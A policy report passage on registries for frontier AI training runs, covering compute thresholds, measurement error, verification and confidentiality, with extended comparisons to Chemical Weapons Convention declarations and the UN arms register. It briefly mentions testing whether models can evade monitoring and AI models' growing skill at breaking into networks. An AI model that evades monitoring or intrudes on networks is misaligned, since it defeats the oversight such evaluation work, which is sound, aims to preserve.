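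Larsen and colleagues share the worry about reinforcement learning but see it as a reason to add further limits, and they would still welcome a limit on perplexity. They think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They also raise a problem that Kaplan's three objections do not cover. Developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods at full scale. If someone stole the methods, or if a company broke the agreement, progress could then jump. They propose limiting research into pretraining methods as well, though such research would be much harder to observe than a training run.

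Kaplan's second and third objections are weaker against a registry than against a limit. A developer has reason to disguise its loss, or to shift its effort to reinforcement learning, if a low figure would force it to stop, but much less reason if a registry only recorded the figure. The incentive would return if governments used the registry to decide which developers had to meet expensive requirements. The first objection applies to a registry and a limit alike, since GPT-4o and o3 would look nearly identical in a record of pretraining loss alone.

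### Combining measures

Kaplan instead proposes that developers keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research and how much humans remain involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed three measures that do not describe individual models: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The last would reveal a shift from one large run to many smaller experiments, which a threshold for single runs misses.

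Each additional measure gives the parties something else to define. "The share of AI research that AI performs" could mean lines of code, hours saved or decisions made, and two companies could report very different figures for similar work. An index like AECI needs an agreed set of benchmarks, which somebody has to replace as they become too easy for models. Training compute has a fixed unit and, for the pretraining stage, a simple formula. A registry can therefore still use it as the figure developers report before a run begins, then add loss after pretraining and capability scores after the remaining stages.

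Measuring the later figures requires access to models that companies have not released. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company with access similar to its staff's and test internal models directly. Kaplan also supports a pause of some days between finishing a new frontier model and using it for further AI research, to give evaluators time to test it. Other developers have made no such joint commitment, so a registry would have to rely on their own declarations or find another way to check them.

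## Proposals to register training runs and ways to check them

Early proposals for an AI registry were national and covered models that were ready for release. Later proposals add international oversight and would have developers report a training run before it starts. At that point a government has only the developer's forecasts, so the value of an entry depends on whether anyone can check it afterwards.

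### From national registries to advance notice

In 2023 the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. All three then worked on the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues, which is deliberately light. It requires no licence and sets no safety standards, and most of the information it asks for is information developers already hold. In the example thresholds, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

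- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while it runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if its training data mainly concern a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or if tests show that it makes work in such a field easier.

Businesses that use a frontier model would have to check that it was registered, so a developer that failed to register would lose customers. The developer could also be fined a percentage of its turnover.

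McKernon and colleagues set the deadline for registration at public release. They argue that an earlier deadline would make entries less reliable and require developers to report many experiments that never leave the laboratory. Other industries register earlier. US drug companies register before clinical trials, pesticide makers before manufacture, and nuclear operators from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm before release, for example if testers lose control of it, and they think governments should eventually have information about models in development too. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 showed that harm before release is a real risk.

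*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes that national governments receive advance notice of frontier training runs. Governments might one day have to approve each run as well. National AI safety institutes would share the expected start dates with one another. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would set common standards and monitor whether countries and companies followed them. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since states took thirteen years after the IAEA's founding to agree on its model for inspections.

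The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing larger clusters of chips. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that they have.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals and outlined their own. Under their proposal, developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and governance, and a network of safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposals they reviewed set their first thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The lower figure would be unworkable for a registry because a student project could afford a run that size, which costs about $1,400 at a rent of $2 an hour per chip.

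### What governments already collect

The EU comes closest to registering frontier runs. A developer that notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP must supply evidence for the compute figure. Developers of smaller general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, must also keep technical documentation on training compute, training time and energy use, and hand it over on request.

Little of this reaches the public. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Neither document has to state the compute used, so a foreign government could see that a model was on the list without learning how large the training run was.

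China has had a registry of algorithms since its 2021 rules on recommendation systems. According to McKernon and colleagues, providers of certain services, including those that generate content, must file their name, the field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The registry's main purpose is to manage effects on public opinion, and it would be of little use for comparing training runs.

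The EU's two-week notice period raises the question of when a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out a typical timetable. Developers plan the infrastructure three to twelve months before training and settle the architecture one to three months before. They test the design on smaller models in the last two to six weeks, and then commit the chips to the training run.

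Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice when they commit chips to a training run, because the forecast is reliable by then and most of the money is still unspent. They estimate that this happens between a few days and four weeks before training. Under the two-week allowance, a company that commits its chips ten days before training could lawfully notify the Commission four days after training starts. Erben and colleagues also suggest a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final.

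### What an entry would contain

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what that could mean for a planned run. Combining his list with the fields in the other two designs gives an entry roughly like this:

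| Field | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Responsible company, parent model | Changes of ownership | Name of any released model |
| Dates | Planned start and end | Actual start, delays | Actual end |
| Compute | Forecast total | Running total | Total for each stage, and how measured |
| Model and data | Planned parameters and tokens, types of data | Changes to the plan | Final figures |
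| Cluster | Owner, location, number and type of chips | Chips in use, share of peak speed | Chip-hours and energy used |
| Capabilities | Developer's prediction | Interim test results | Pretraining loss, test scores |
| Oversight | Security measures, appointed evaluators | Security breaches | Evaluators' findings |

Belfield thinks the burden would be small, because a company about to spend heavily on a training run already has the plans. Officials can also use the fields to check one another, because the model and the cluster each imply a compute total. If a developer forecasts a modest model but reserves a huge cluster for six months, an official can ask the developer to explain the mismatch.

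An entry also needs a permanent identifier, so that later incident reports can be linked to the run that produced the model. The entry should record whether the run finished, stopped early or led to no release. Otherwise, nobody could tell old forecasts in the registry from entries for real models.

Developers often produce many versions of a model, and registering each one in full would be tedious. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group versions into a family and file a complete new entry only when a version exceeds the family's largest by, say, 20% in compute, size or data. Each version has to be compared with the last complete entry, because if it is compared only with the version before it, five successive increases of 15% would double the compute without triggering a new entry.

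Continuous training is harder to register because a developer that updates one model indefinitely has no clear start or end to report. Erben and colleagues suggest that notice could be due when the developer commits to a training programme it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. A registry could also ask for a running total every quarter.

### Five runs and two thresholds

Suppose two countries, North and South, contribute to a registry. North sets the threshold for frontier runs at 10^25 FLOP, and South sets it at 10^26. Their developers carry out five runs in a year.

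| Run | Country | Measured compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Country's own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 3 × 10^24 | No | No | Not frontier |
| 2 | North | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Frontier |
| 3 | South | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Not frontier |
| 4 | North | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Frontier |
| 5 | South | 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Frontier |

If the registry stores each run's measured compute, countries can keep their own definitions of a frontier run and apply them to the same list. North would count four frontier runs, South would count one, and a third country with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would count five.

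If the registry stores only each country's label, it lists runs 2, 4 and 5 as frontier. No single compute threshold could produce that set, because run 3, which is excluded, used nearly six times as much compute as run 2, which is included. No one can correct the list later, because it never included the figures needed.

Storing the measurement solves the problem only for runs that someone reports. If South collects nothing below 10^26, run 3 never enters the registry. North then filters at 10^25, finds three runs instead of four, and cannot tell that one is missing. The joint list is complete only above the highest reporting threshold any member uses. If South later lowers its threshold to 10^25, its figures will appear to jump even if its developers have changed nothing.

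A reporting floor below every national threshold would close the gap but produce more entries. Erben and colleagues instead recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and they doubted that the regulator could assess so many. Their concern is about expert evaluation, which is slow and expensive, whereas two thousand short entries in a database are manageable.

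Measurement error causes a different problem. Run 4 is 4% below South's threshold. Suppose its developer estimated 8 × 10^25 FLOP from parameters and tokens, and 1.2 × 10^26 from chips and running time. Erben and colleagues recommend combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum), which gives 9.6 × 10^25. The ordinary average is exactly 10^26, equal to the threshold. The choice of average therefore affects how close the run comes to the threshold. Used alone, the first estimate would put the run 20% below the threshold and the second would put it 20% above.

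Gaps of this size are common. Across 23 models with both estimates, the study found an average difference of a factor of 1.4, and it puts the maximum at about two. McKernon and colleagues would require reported compute to be within 10% of an independent assessment. An honest developer could fail that test only because the assessor used the other method, so the rule works only if both sides use the same method and count the same stages. With an error of up to a factor of two, runs 2, 3 and 4 could each cross a threshold, while runs 1 and 5 are clear of one. An entry should therefore give both estimates and a range, and the parties need a rule for runs whose range includes a threshold.

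### Checking a declared figure

The two methods of estimating compute also provide the cheapest check on a declaration. Suppose that a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, for a model with 300 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens. The parameter formula agrees:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer also reports using 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, for 50 days. At 40% of peak speed, they would have performed about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the declared figure and above the threshold. The two accounts match if the chips averaged only 21% of peak. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, so 21% is possible, but a regulator would have good reason to ask for the utilisation logs.

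Energy use provides a third estimate. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster uses about 17 gigawatt-hours in 50 days. A reported 40 gigawatt-hours would suggest more chips or a longer run.

This method can be used now. Developers must already keep the relevant documents, and under the AI Act's timetable the Commission's powers to demand them and impose fines took effect in August 2026. But the method is imprecise. The study's example of an implausibly large discrepancy is one of more than tenfold, and the EU's and California's thresholds themselves differ by a factor of ten. Smaller discrepancies can prompt questions but prove little. A developer whose documents were all consistently false would also pass, since most of the figures come from the developer.

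Cloud providers have independent records of the chips that developers rent from them. To bill a customer, a provider has to know how many chips the customer used and for how long, and it can often tell how the chips were connected. The number of chips and the time used give an upper limit on the customer's training compute. The true figure could be much lower, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. The records are less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, and one provider's records do not cover work done elsewhere.

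Erben and colleagues consider it technically feasible but legally difficult to check a developer's declared figure against its cloud provider's data. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether regulators can demand cloud providers' data under the AI Act. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud provider to confirm the figure. An international registry could make that confirmation a standard attachment to each entry.

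### Finding runs that nobody declared

Investigators have no declaration to check when a training run is undeclared, so they have to start with the chips, the finished model or the people involved.

One approach is to find out who has enough chips for a frontier training run. The 2023 US executive order told companies to report clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, and told cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Both duties lost this legal basis when the order was revoked, and the later frontier AI laws in California and New York did not replace them. Governments can still map many clusters from company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity use.

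The usefulness of such a map depends on the size of the runs to be tracked. A cluster at the order's reporting level has about 100,000 chips of the kind in the example above. At 40% of peak, it completes a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips, which would not have been on the map, completes a run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Tracking frontier runs below 10^26 FLOP therefore requires watching smaller clusters, which are more numerous and mostly do other work.

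Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes tracking advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity, and its sellers and owners would report every transfer. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would check for missing chips. Tracking would show where the chips were but not what they were computing.

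The paper describes a scheme to detect unreported runs in which an auditor sends small cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, but it may also be serving customers, so a late answer is only a clue. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work. Inspectors could visit the largest data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment, much as inspectors visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

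More ambitious designs would have chips log their own activity for later inspection. The technology for a complete system did not exist when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, and they thought building one would need a concerted effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers. None of the frontier laws in the EU, California, New York or South Korea requires such a system.

Investigators can also work backwards from a finished model. An unusually good score from a supposedly small run could indicate unreported compute. This check needs no secret information, but it requires an up-to-date curve relating scores to compute. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a curve that is 16 months old overstates the compute fourfold, so an honest developer with an efficient method would look like one that had hidden three quarters of its run. Investigators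 also can't use this check on a model that the developer keeps entirely in-house.

Employees may know about such a model. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend secure reporting channels for staff at developers and cloud providers. Tips are unpredictable, but they are the only method on the study's list that does not lose effectiveness as training needs fewer chips.

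### Who sees which fields

Developers have commercial reasons to keep much of an entry secret. Rivals could use the compute figure to estimate costs and likely performance, and the end date to guess the release date. A description of the training data could reveal a valuable source or help a copyright holder to sue. Attackers could exploit other fields, such as the location of a cluster or the weak points in its defences.

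McKernon and colleagues would keep almost everything confidential within government. The public could look up only whether a model was registered. They also worry about whether the government can keep the data secure, citing the 2015 breach of the US personnel office that exposed 22.1 million records, so their design leaves out the location of clusters.

Belfield would collect the location of a training run and at least consider publishing it. He argues that the largest clusters are hard to hide because outsiders can see the power plants and gas turbines that supply them. On security, a company could say publicly whether it had met its commitments and give the details only to the government. Belfield also weighs the commercial cost of disclosing dates, compute and data against the benefit to people who need time to prepare, from safety testers to schools, but does not decide which matters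 more.

His argument about location is convincing for the very largest sites but weaker for a cluster of 10,000 chips, which could be one part of an ordinary data centre. A registry that covered frontier training on smaller clusters would therefore collect locations that really are secret.

Rounding the compute figure brings back the problem with labels. If the registry publishes only that run 3 used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a country with a threshold of 5 × 10^25 cannot tell whether the run qualifies. The registry could instead keep exact figures private and tell members how many runs exceed whatever threshold they choose. It would have to limit the number of questions, because a member who learns that one run exceeds 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP and none exceeds 7.1 × 10^25 knows that run's compute almost exactly.

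Sending entries through a government also reduces a legal risk, because rivals that exchange plans directly may break competition law. Belfield sees no such problem with reporting to a government or to the public.

Sharing registry information across borders is harder, because a government may regard a foreign member as a threat to its own companies. In an earlier paper, Belfield thinks an international agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China, partly because of fears of espionage. A wider registry could hold a short version of each entry, with the developer, dates and compute, while national authorities kept the architecture, chip logs and locations. But checking an entry requires the records that the national authorities kept, so other members would have to trust the national authority's word or agree on inspectors who could see the full file.

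## Chemical weapons declarations under disputed thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons worldwide, and international inspectors visit the plants that its members declare. When the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997, members had agreed which chemicals plants must declare and in what quantities, but not how dilute a mixture had to be for a plant to leave it out. They took three years to settle that limit for some chemicals and more than twelve for others, and they filed declarations throughout.

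### Which chemicals, and how much

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the treaty for its 193 member states. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and legitimate uses. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, gives the criteria. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, have little or no peaceful purpose, and states may make them only in small amounts at declared facilities. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals have large civilian markets. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

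For everything outside Schedule 1, a plant's duties depend on how much it handles in a year.

| Chemical | Declare above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2A*) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Amiton and PFIB (the rest of Schedule 2A) | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Weapon ingredients such as thiodiglycol (Schedule 2B) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
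| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 quantities cover production, processing and consumption. According to the UK government's guidance *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), they are one-tenth of the levels at which the OPCW may inspect. A plant that handles 300 kg of amiton therefore files a declaration but is not normally inspected. The last row, which is also in the threshold table of NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, covers ordinary chemical plants because some of them could switch to making weapons.

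The schedules determine what a plant must declare, but whether something counts as a chemical weapon depends on its purpose. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog and not listed in any of the three schedules. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General said that the ban covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory. The treaty thus has a broad definition for the prohibition and a narrow, measurable one for declarations. Having both matters because the schedules change slowly. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), members first amended them in 2019, when they added three families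 of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1.

### The dispute over dilute mixtures

Factories often handle a listed chemical as one part of a mixture. The treaty required them to declare a dilute mixture if the total weight of the chemical, and the ease of recovering it, posed a risk to the treaty's aims, but it left the percentage limit to guidelines not yet written. A low limit would cover more material that someone could purify into a weapon, but it would also require more plants to make declarations. For example, PFIB, a very poisonous gas, forms as an unwanted by-product when companies make non-stick plastics, so a low limit would cover factories that have no interest in producing it.

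The negotiators who prepared for the treaty's launch left the question unresolved and passed it to the members' annual conference. By April 1998, the OPCW's director-general was reporting that countries applied different national rules. The conference's first decision, *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (OPCW, 1999), warned that this could lead to "uneven implementation" of declarations and inspections. Under its test, a plant site would have to declare if the amount of the chemical exceeded the quantity threshold and its concentration exceeded a limit "yet to be determined".

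The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (May 2000) set a limit for the less dangerous groups of chemicals. Plants need not declare mixtures containing 30% or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical. The conference asked members to apply this limit by 1 January 2002. It referred the limit for Schedule 2A chemicals to the OPCW's scientific advisers, hoping to decide a year later.

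The advisers reported in February 2001, but the members did not decide for almost nine more years. A review conference in 2008 "noted with concern" that the issue was still open. Since the scientific advice was available for most of that time, a lack of expertise cannot explain the delay. The decisions themselves mention economic and administrative costs. Finally, on 2 December 2009, members adopted *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (OPCW, 2009), which exempt two kinds of mixture:

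- those containing 1% or less of the chemical;
- those containing more than 1% and up to 10%, if the plant's annual amount is below the level for inspection.

Disagreement continued after adoption because each country still had to change its own law. At the time, the United States exempted mixtures containing less than 30% of a Schedule 2A chemical. In 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible, asked businesses how a lower limit would affect them. The new rule took effect in July 2023, more than thirteen years after the OPCW decision (Federal Register, 2023). It cut the limit to 10%, according to *Revised Guidelines on Chemical Weapons Convention Impact on Schedule 2A Chemicals*, a report in the trade publication WTTL. In July 2025 the OPCW was still asking members whether they had applied the 2009 guidelines (*Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4*,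 2025).

### One mixture under two rules

Suppose that in 2015 two plants each processed 4 tonnes of a mixture containing 20% amiton. One was in the United States and the other in a country that had adopted the 2009 guidelines. Each plant handled

4,000 kg × 0.20 = 800 kg of amiton,

which is eight times the declaration threshold. The American plant did not have to declare any of it, because 20% is below 30%. The other plant had to declare all 800 kg. Anyone who compared the two countries' declarations would have concluded that only one of them processed amiton. Once the US limit fell to 10%, the American plant had to declare too, and US figures would have risen by 800 kg with no change at the plant.

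This table shows how the later rule applies to other mixtures. The chemicals are amiton and PFIB, which both have thresholds of 100 kg for declaration and 1 tonne for inspection.

| Mixture processed in a year | Listed chemical in it | 30% limit | 2009 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne at 40% | 400 kg | Declare | Declare |
| 4 tonnes at 20% | 800 kg | Exempt | Declare |
| 10 tonnes at 8% | 800 kg | Exempt | Exempt |
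| 20 tonnes at 8% | 1.6 tonnes | Exempt | Declare |
| 250 tonnes at 0.8% | 2 tonnes | Exempt | Exempt |

Under the 30% limit, only the plant with the least of the chemical has to declare. The 2009 guidelines improve on this by giving total weight more influence at medium concentrations. They still exempt the plant with the most, on the grounds that extracting 2 tonnes from 250 tonnes of very dilute liquid would be laborious.

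The members disagreed about what counted towards the 100 kg threshold, not about the threshold itself or the list of chemicals. Disagreements over whether synthetic data or reinforcement learning counts towards a model's training compute are of the same kind. Nobody can now reconstruct the entries that a high limit kept out, and the same is true of training runs below a country's reporting threshold. The dispute did little harm because it didn't cover pure and concentrated chemicals, which are the easiest to turn into weapons.

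### How outsiders check the declarations

Companies report to a national authority, which compiles the country's declaration and sends it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In Britain that authority is the energy ministry, which has powers under a 1996 Act of Parliament, according to its inspection guide (DESNZ, 2016). Declarations of the past year's activity are due within 90 days of the year's end. Companies must also forecast their work with Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins.

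The OPCW publishes the date on which each state filed its declaration, but not the contents. Its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 72 states had declared their 2025 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2026. Six of them filed "nil" declarations, meaning that they had nothing to report. The previous year, 76 states met the deadline, and late filers brought the total to 101, including Belgium, which was a day late, and Kuwait, which was almost a year late. An AI registry would benefit from nil declarations, which distinguish a country with no frontier runs from one that has not looked for any, and from published filing dates, which put some pressure on late filers without revealing any company's secrets.

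OPCW inspectors then visit some of the declared sites. In 2025 they carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at other chemical plants. Nearly two-thirds of the inspections were at this last group, which is of interest because of what the plants could make. By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had completed 4,891 industry inspections since 1997. Inspectors can take samples, and the OPCW maintains a network of outside laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests. It planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned in March 2026 that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

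Companies tolerate these visits partly because the treaty limits what inspectors see, so inspectors can check compliance without learning trade secrets. During a challenge inspection, which one member can demand of another at short notice, the host may use "managed access", which allows it to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

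The OPCW classifies the confidential information it receives as restricted, protected or highly protected. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (OPCW, 2025) describes the policy as a balance between states disclosing enough to demonstrate compliance and the organisation protecting what they disclose. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign that could have exposed confidential files or given attackers control of its systems. A central registry of training runs would attract similar attacks, and recent AI models are much better at breaking into networks than the attackers the OPCW had to plan for in 1997.

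### What the declarations missed

Members have destroyed all 72,304 tons of the chemical weapons they declared. That total excludes undeclared weapons, and Syria left out a great deal. After Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, the OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. In January 2016 it confirmed that the declared weapons were gone, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. Inspectors documented numerous chemical attacks after 2013 and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces.

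From 2014 onwards, OPCW staff checking Syria's declaration identified 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of possibly undeclared agents and munitions. But finding what was missing depended heavily on the fall of the Assad government in December 2024. The new authorities gave inspectors access to sites, former weapons experts and more than 50,000 pages of documents. Even so, 19 of the 26 issues were still open in March 2026, and over 100 locations may have played a part in the programme. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026.

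Evidence can easily disappear even when a government cooperates. Experts from the old programme told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo, and the organisation asked the authorities to leave them there. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said that somebody had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier, and there the inspectors found pieces that may have come from gas cylinders.

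No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's most powerful tool. The accused state cannot refuse one, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it. The threat of an inspection may deter some cheating, but it did not deter Syria, and other governments evidently preferred less confrontational methods even when they had strong suspicions.

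### Comparing chemicals with training runs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for controlling AI compute. It argues that chemical plants, like data centres, mostly do legitimate work, and that harmful production is hard to distinguish from the rest and easy to conceal. Governments still manage to oversee the plants with declarations, inspections and supply controls.

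*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) disputes comparisons of this kind. Arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. AI has no equivalent way to detect a harmful outcome in advance, and techniques for examining a model's inner workings do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

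The objection is convincing for capability thresholds, because two laboratories that test a sample for sarin should get the same answer, while two teams that test a model for hacking ability may not. It is weaker for a registry of compute, because chips, electricity and time are physical quantities. Chemical inspectors also cannot rely on samples alone, since a sample shows which chemical is in a tank today and at what concentration, but not how many tonnes the plant made last year. For that, they need production records and a rough idea of the equipment's capacity, much as a compute inspector would need chip logs and the size of the cluster.

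When records are false, inspectors can find more physical evidence of chemical production than of AI training. Chemical production can leave residues in pipes and soil. At one Syrian site in 2025, a sample tested positive for a warfare agent and its breakdown products. A finished AI model shows how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens or reinforcement learning attempts went into it, and the chips that trained it look the same afterwards. Inspectors would have to arrive during a training run or rely on logs that the developer could not alter.

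Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about visits, arguing in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical checks that do not exist yet. That is plausible for confirming the number of chips or catching a run in progress, but inspections would not recover the history of a run that ended six months ago.

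Commercial secrecy could block inspections altogether. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that in the 1990s the US drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. That treaty still has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states have notoriously violated it. The tampering checks that Belfield proposes for large data centres would work somewhat like managed access, since inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips or racks without seeing the model.

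Other parts of the chemical system need little adaptation. An AI registry could also set a higher threshold for inspection than for declaration, for example by registering runs from 10^25 FLOP and reserving visits for those above 10^26. Like the OPCW, it could inspect sites based on their capacity, which would mean visiting some large data centres that had declared no frontier run.

Setting thresholds at the treaty's pace would not work for AI. A limit on amiton set in 2009 still makes sense because the chemistry of amiton has not changed. But members took three years to make the easier of their two decisions, and in that time the compute needed for a given level of AI performance would fall more than twentyfold at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

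*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would also have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, using information that the treaty's technical body could not filter or withhold. This could reduce the two governments' need to accuse each other publicly to get information. But it would also give them direct access to rivals' commercial data, which the OPCW's confidentiality rules are meant to prevent.

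Another advantage of the chemical treaty is that states lose trade by staying outside it. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and may sell them Schedule 3 chemicals only with a certificate of peaceful use. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty. Access to advanced chips could give countries a comparable reason to join an AI registry, but only if chip-making countries agreed to withhold the chips from those that stayed out.

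## The UN arms register and its revised categories

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a voluntary registry in which governments report each year how many tanks, warships and other major weapons they exported and imported. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, it has no binding declarations or inspectors, and a government that reports nothing faces no penalty. Governments have revised several of its categories since the first reports in 1993 without interrupting the reporting.

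### Who settles the categories

Iraq imported a large arsenal before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The UN General Assembly created the register in December 1991 so that governments could notice such a build-up early and reconsider their sales. The register listed seven categories of weapon and asked every member for yearly figures on exports and imports. It also invited members to report the weapons they already held and those they bought from domestic manufacturers, though this was a weaker request.

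In 1992, a panel of government technical experts worked out how to run the register. Since then, a new group of governmental experts has reviewed it roughly every three years. The groups work by consensus, so a single objection can block a change, and the Assembly then votes on what they recommend. The 2016 group included officials from China, Russia and the United States. Its report for the United Nations (2016) describes the earlier changes and many proposals that the group discussed but did not recommend. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a later change to the helicopter category.

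| Category | Changes | Proposals the 2016 group did not recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | None by 2016 | Remove the minimum weight of 16.5 tonnes |
| Armoured combat vehicles | None by 2016 | Add command, recovery and bridge-laying vehicles |
| Large-calibre artillery | Minimum calibre cut from 100 mm to 75 mm (2003) | Cut it to 50 mm or 35 mm |
| Combat aircraft | Armed drones named in the heading (2016) | Add refuelling and reconnaissance aircraft |
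| Attack helicopters | Armed drones with rotors named (2022) | Add troop transports |
| Warships | Minimum size cut from 750 to 500 tonnes (2006) | Cut it to 150 tonnes |
| Missiles and launchers | Portable air-defence missiles added (2003) | Add other ground-to-air missiles; lower or drop the minimum range |

Changes like these can distort comparisons over time. Suppose a country imports ten 155 mm howitzers and sixty 82 mm mortars every year. Under the original artillery threshold it reports 10 items, and under the 2003 threshold it reports 70. The reporting form has a "Remarks" column, which the 1997 expert group encouraged governments to use. A reader can subtract the mortars and continue the old series only if the government names its weapons there.

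The need for consensus also made some of the register's categories inconsistent. The register covers air-defence missiles that one person can carry but not the larger ground-to-air missiles that defend cities. The 2003 group of experts added the portable missiles "on an exceptional basis", a few months after attackers in Kenya fired two at an Israeli airliner, but could not agree to add the larger ones.

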